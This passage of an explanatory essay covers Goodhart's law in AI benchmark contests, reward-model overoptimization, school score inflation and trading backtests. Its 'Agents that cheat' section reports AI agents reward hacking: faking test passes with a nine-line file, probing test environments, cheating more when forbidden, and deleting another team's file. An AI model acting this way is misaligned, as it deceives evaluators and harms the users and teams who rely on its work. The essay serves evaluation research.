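- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise. Choosing whatever has a high M also chooses high noise, so G is on average lower than M suggests.
- Extremal: M tracked G in the range where people had observed both, but selection pushes into a range where it doesn't. Either the old relationship was only an approximation, or something changes beyond a threshold.
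- Causal: somebody acts on the measure, or on something that affects it, and the action breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters marks raises M and leaves G where it was.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant model a payment for doing well on a measure as adding that measure to the recipient's own goal. A prize for the top benchmark score likewise adds a high score to an entrant's aims.

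| What went wrong in the contest | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|
| The winner was the luckiest of many entries | Regressional |
| Entrants tuned to one test set | Regressional, or adversarial if deliberate |
| Test answers leaked | Causal or adversarial |
| The grader passed wrong work | Extremal, causal or adversarial |
| The gain didn't carry over to other kinds of task | Extremal or causal |
| The sample was too small | None |

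Several rows have more than one label because "adversarial" describes who caused the problem, while the other three labels describe how it happened. For example, programmers wrote a project's software tests to check ordinary human fixes, but agents trained to pass tests may produce odd fixes that nobody anticipated, which is an extremal problem. Wang and colleagues also showed that a nine-line file could make every test on SWE-bench report a pass. That problem is causal, and it is also adversarial if an entrant adds such a file on purpose.

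Manheim and Garrabrant give an example from schools of gains that don't carry over. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests usually rise and fall together, and a teacher then trains general test-taking skills. Both scores may go up, but they become less closely related because the training has changed one of the things that linked them. An entrant who teaches a model a harness's answer format may have a similar effect on every benchmark that uses that harness.

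Leakage is the hardest case to classify. The ORO entrants who stored product numbers in their code were plainly adversarial. If a developer's web crawl collected the answers years before the contest, nobody was aiming at the score, and it is doubtful whether Goodhart's law applies at all. The contest will still favour entries built on a model trained on that data. An agent that looks up a published fix falls between these cases, because the entrant may not know it did so. CAISI's category of "solution contamination" doesn't depend on motive. It covers any information that the evaluator didn't intend the agent to have and that a realistic setting wouldn't offer. An organiser can check what an agent had access to more easily than what anyone intended.

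### When more pressure makes things worse

Selection can exaggerate progress or stop producing it, depending on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal curve, choosing a higher measure still yields more of the goal, but the gain is smaller than the increase in the measure. If very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scorers are worse than those just below them.

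Luck changes pass rates by amounts that are roughly normally distributed, because a pass rate averages over many tasks, but cheating does not. Suppose 1,000 entries have true scores averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck adds random variation with a standard deviation of another 5 points. The winner will score about 73% and have a true score of about 61%, so the contest has found a good entry but overstated how good it is. If ten entries of average ability copy the answers and score 95%, one of them will win, and the sponsor would have done as well by picking an entry at random.

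### Reward models in AI training

AI developers met the same problem when they began training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimize for a reward model's ratings before quality falls. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a large reward model stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then selected answers, or trained a model, to get high ratings from the smaller reward models, and tracked the large model's ratings as the "true" reward.

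The simplest way to push is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far this moves the output from normal, rank all possible answers from 0 to 1 by their rating. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has the density n·u^(n−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

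KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. That is 0 for one answer, 1.4 for ten, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. It rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β 0.25, for example, the peak would come at about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers a third of the gain would be gone, even though the small model's rating was still going up. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000, which is good evidence that the curve is more than a convenient fit.

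For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The decline also helps to separate the mechanisms, because ordinary noise can make the true reward rise more slowly than the rating but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on, and selection then favors answers so long that this no longer holds.

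These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, but later work has found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Penalizing long answers didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence adds nothing, and adding comparisons increases the gain very slowly. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

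### Agents that cheat

In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their results because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable enough. Models can now reward hack, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in over 30% of evaluation runs in 2025.

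Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can distort a score. At the security company Dreadnode, 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 transcripts were audited for cheating. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some individual scores were up to five times too high. Telling models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But an organiser can't rely on a rule in the prompt, because four models cheated more after being told not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test environment.

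In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, including some not shown on the tracker's front page.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
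|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal.

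These rates don't measure how much a benchmark score is inflated. They also cover behavior other than fooling a grader, such as when one agent, asked to free up disk space, deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the bottom of the table, faked a software component on only 3 of 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. That count covers just one trick, but the contrast with the table suggests that cheating depends on the opportunities a test offers as well as on the model. Counts may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

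An honest contest entrant can therefore submit a cheating entry. Someone who tries several models and keeps the one with the highest score, without reading the transcripts, will tend to pick the one that cheats most successfully.

### School tests with and without consequences

US states test pupils regularly and have often rewarded or punished schools for the results. A federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), covers only a sample of pupils and has no consequences for their schools. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines score inflation as gains on a high-stakes test that outpace those on a low-stakes one, and reports considerable inflation in several states whose tests were quite different.

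In a classic 1991 study, the education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues examined a school district that had switched to a new test. Third-graders' maths results had dropped by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils whose teachers no longer prepared them for it, and these pupils did about half a school year worse than earlier classes had. The recovery had come from getting used to the new test, and perhaps the earlier high scores had come from getting used to the old one.

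Koretz and Sheila Barron then compared Kentucky's state test with NAEP in 1998. In fourth-grade reading, scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores didn't rise. In fourth-grade maths, the gains over four years were about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP, so a little over a quarter of the gain appeared on NAEP.

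Texas had a similar dispute. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* raised serious questions about the state's gains, based partly on three other tests given in 20 elementary schools. Fuller, Wright and colleagues (2007) looked at fourth-graders' scores nationally after the No Child Left Behind law raised the stakes in 2002. Scores on many states' own tests kept rising, but earlier growth on NAEP had largely faded. NAEP maths scores kept rising, though more slowly than before, so some of the progress was real.

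A gap between state test and NAEP results may partly reflect real learning, because a state may test topics that NAEP leaves out. The cause of score inflation is also disputed. In the 1980s, nearly every US state was found to be reporting above-average scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critical essay named after a fictional town where all the children are above average, argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes and "teaching to the test" is thin and relies heavily on the 1991 study, which named neither the district nor the tests. It also objects to researchers who rule out deliberate cheating by educators. It is similarly hard to tell tuning from leakage in an AI contest, because a second test can show that a gain is inflated but not whether people practised too narrowly or saw the questions.

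### Trading strategies tested on the past

Investors can test a trading strategy on old prices before risking money on it, which they call backtesting. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's average yearly return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Over y years, a worthless strategy's measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best of N independent worthless strategies should therefore score about

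κ_N/√y,

with the same constant κ_N as for the luckiest of N contest entries. Five years of prices and 45 strategies give a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would find attractive. Keeping the luckiest of 1,000 down to 1 would take more than ten years of prices.

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and two co-authors prove that relatively few attempts are enough to produce an impressive backtest. Because analysts rarely report how many attempts they made, investors can't tell how much of the result to believe. Leaderboard readers face the same problem when entrants test versions privately.

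Quantopian ran something close to an open competition in this field. Anyone could write a strategy on its website, and the company offered to fund the best ones. A post on its forum, *portfolio structure and overfitting*, warned users that backtest results are much like Kaggle's public leaderboard, and that the more they worked to improve those results, the more likely they were to overfit.

A 2016 paper by Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies, covering 2010 to 2015, with the strategies' performance from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that each backtest statistic explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results. The correlation between backtested and later annual returns was negative.

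Part of that failure is noise, because eight or nine months is a very short test for an investment. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, a backtest would explain only about 8% of the variation in their performance over such a period, even without overfitting. But Wiecki and colleagues found that strategies fell further short of their backtests the more often their writers had tested them. Repeated tuning would produce that pattern, which short-term noise doesn't explain.

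### Knowledge, attempts and later checks

| | Open AI contest | AI training | Schools | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the number | Entrants who know the rules | A training program, and sometimes the agent | Teachers and officials | Analysts and search programs |
| Attempts | Hundreds or thousands | Often millions of scored answers | A few tests a year | Thousands, at little cost |
| Later check on the goal | Fresh tasks, within days | Human judgement, at high cost | A second test | Real profits, over years |
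| Do others copy winners? | Often at once | Mostly within one company | Slowly | Rarely, as firms keep them secret |
| Who pays for a false gain | The sponsor and later users | The developer and users | Pupils | Investors |

An open AI contest with public tasks combines two things that can inflate scores, knowledge of the test and a large number of attempts. Kentucky's test-score gains were mostly inflated even though schools get very few attempts, because teachers know what a test looks like and can prepare pupils for it. A program that searches through trading rules works without knowledge of markets or intent to deceive, but it tries so many rules that some will look excellent by chance.

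When many investors trade on a real pattern in prices, their trades tend to remove it, which is very close to what Goodhart originally described. In AI contests, by contrast, a real improvement in repairing software still works after others copy it, though any trick in the winning entry spreads along with it.

A contest organiser can check whether a gain is real much faster than a school or an investor can. A trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs almost four years of trading before its record is typically two standard errors above zero. Checking a five-point gain on a coding benchmark takes about 620 new tasks, given typical disagreement between entries, and the runs can be finished in a day.

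The person who raised a score often doesn't lose money when the gain turns out to be false. A trader who invests their own savings does, but an entrant paid for a record public score keeps the whole prize unless the organiser withholds part of it until the gain also appears on new tasks.

### How leaderboards steer effort

A leaderboard can also distort development without anyone gaming it. In November 2026 Raman, Fang and Chen, in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), modelled developers who divide their investment among several capabilities. Each developer i maximises its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs:

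u_i = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(total investment).

Here N is the number of developers, θ_ik is developer i's level in capability k, w_k is the weight the evaluator gives that capability, and σ turns a lead into a probability of winning.

Suppose identical developers invest in two capabilities, each of which rises with the logarithm of one plus the amount invested, and pay 0.02 per unit. With equal weights and the usual logistic curve for σ, each developer invests 5.25 units in each capability. If the evaluator changes the weights to 80% and 20%, each developer invests 9 units in the first capability and 1.5 in the second. Total investment is the same, but the first capability rises from 1.83 to 2.30 and the second falls from 1.83 to 0.92. A capability with a weight below 8% gets no investment. Every score in this example is accurate, and a developer that reported only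 the first capability would be reporting real progress.

Raman and colleagues also show that developers with different strengths may specialise instead of all making the same kind of model. They compared the theory with ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% from July 2024, while some developers kept their strengths. Raman and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that leaderboards caused the changes. Developers also learn from each other's papers and want to please the same customers.

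The crowding matters for anyone who pays for records, because when the best entries are closer together and the scores are as noisy as before, more of the wins are due to luck. The model leaves out both luck and cheating, so it describes the best case for a leaderboard, in which effort produces real ability and the evaluator's weights determine which kind.

### What Goodhart's law leaves out

Goodhart's law alone is not enough reason to dismiss contest gains, because some false gains arise without gaming and some competitive pressure does good. If ten equally able entrants submit one entry each and never see a score, the winner's score will still be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional Goodhart. Yet the prize has not broken the link between scores and ability, because each score is still the true score plus luck, as it was before the prize.

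The part of a winner's score that comes from luck can be corrected for by scaling down the winner's lead over the average entry. If luck varies as much as the true scores do, a winner that scores 65% among entries averaging 50% probably has a true score of about 57.5%. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat. No such correction works for an entry that has copied the answers, because the size of its error doesn't depend on how much luck varies.

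Small samples and repaired graders can also produce apparent gains without any pressure on the measure.

Optimizing for a reasonable measure can also produce the improvement the sponsor wanted. Ten years of competition on ImageNet produced image classifiers that kept their lead when tested on new pictures, and the entrants in ECDSA.Fail did shrink the circuit. Even in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have ended with a higher true reward than at the start.

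An organiser can look for that peak while a contest is running by giving each new champion a hidden test and keeping the results secret so that nobody can tune to them. While hidden scores rise along with public ones, the prize money is paying for progress. If hidden scores level off while the public record continues to climb, the organiser should replace the public tasks.
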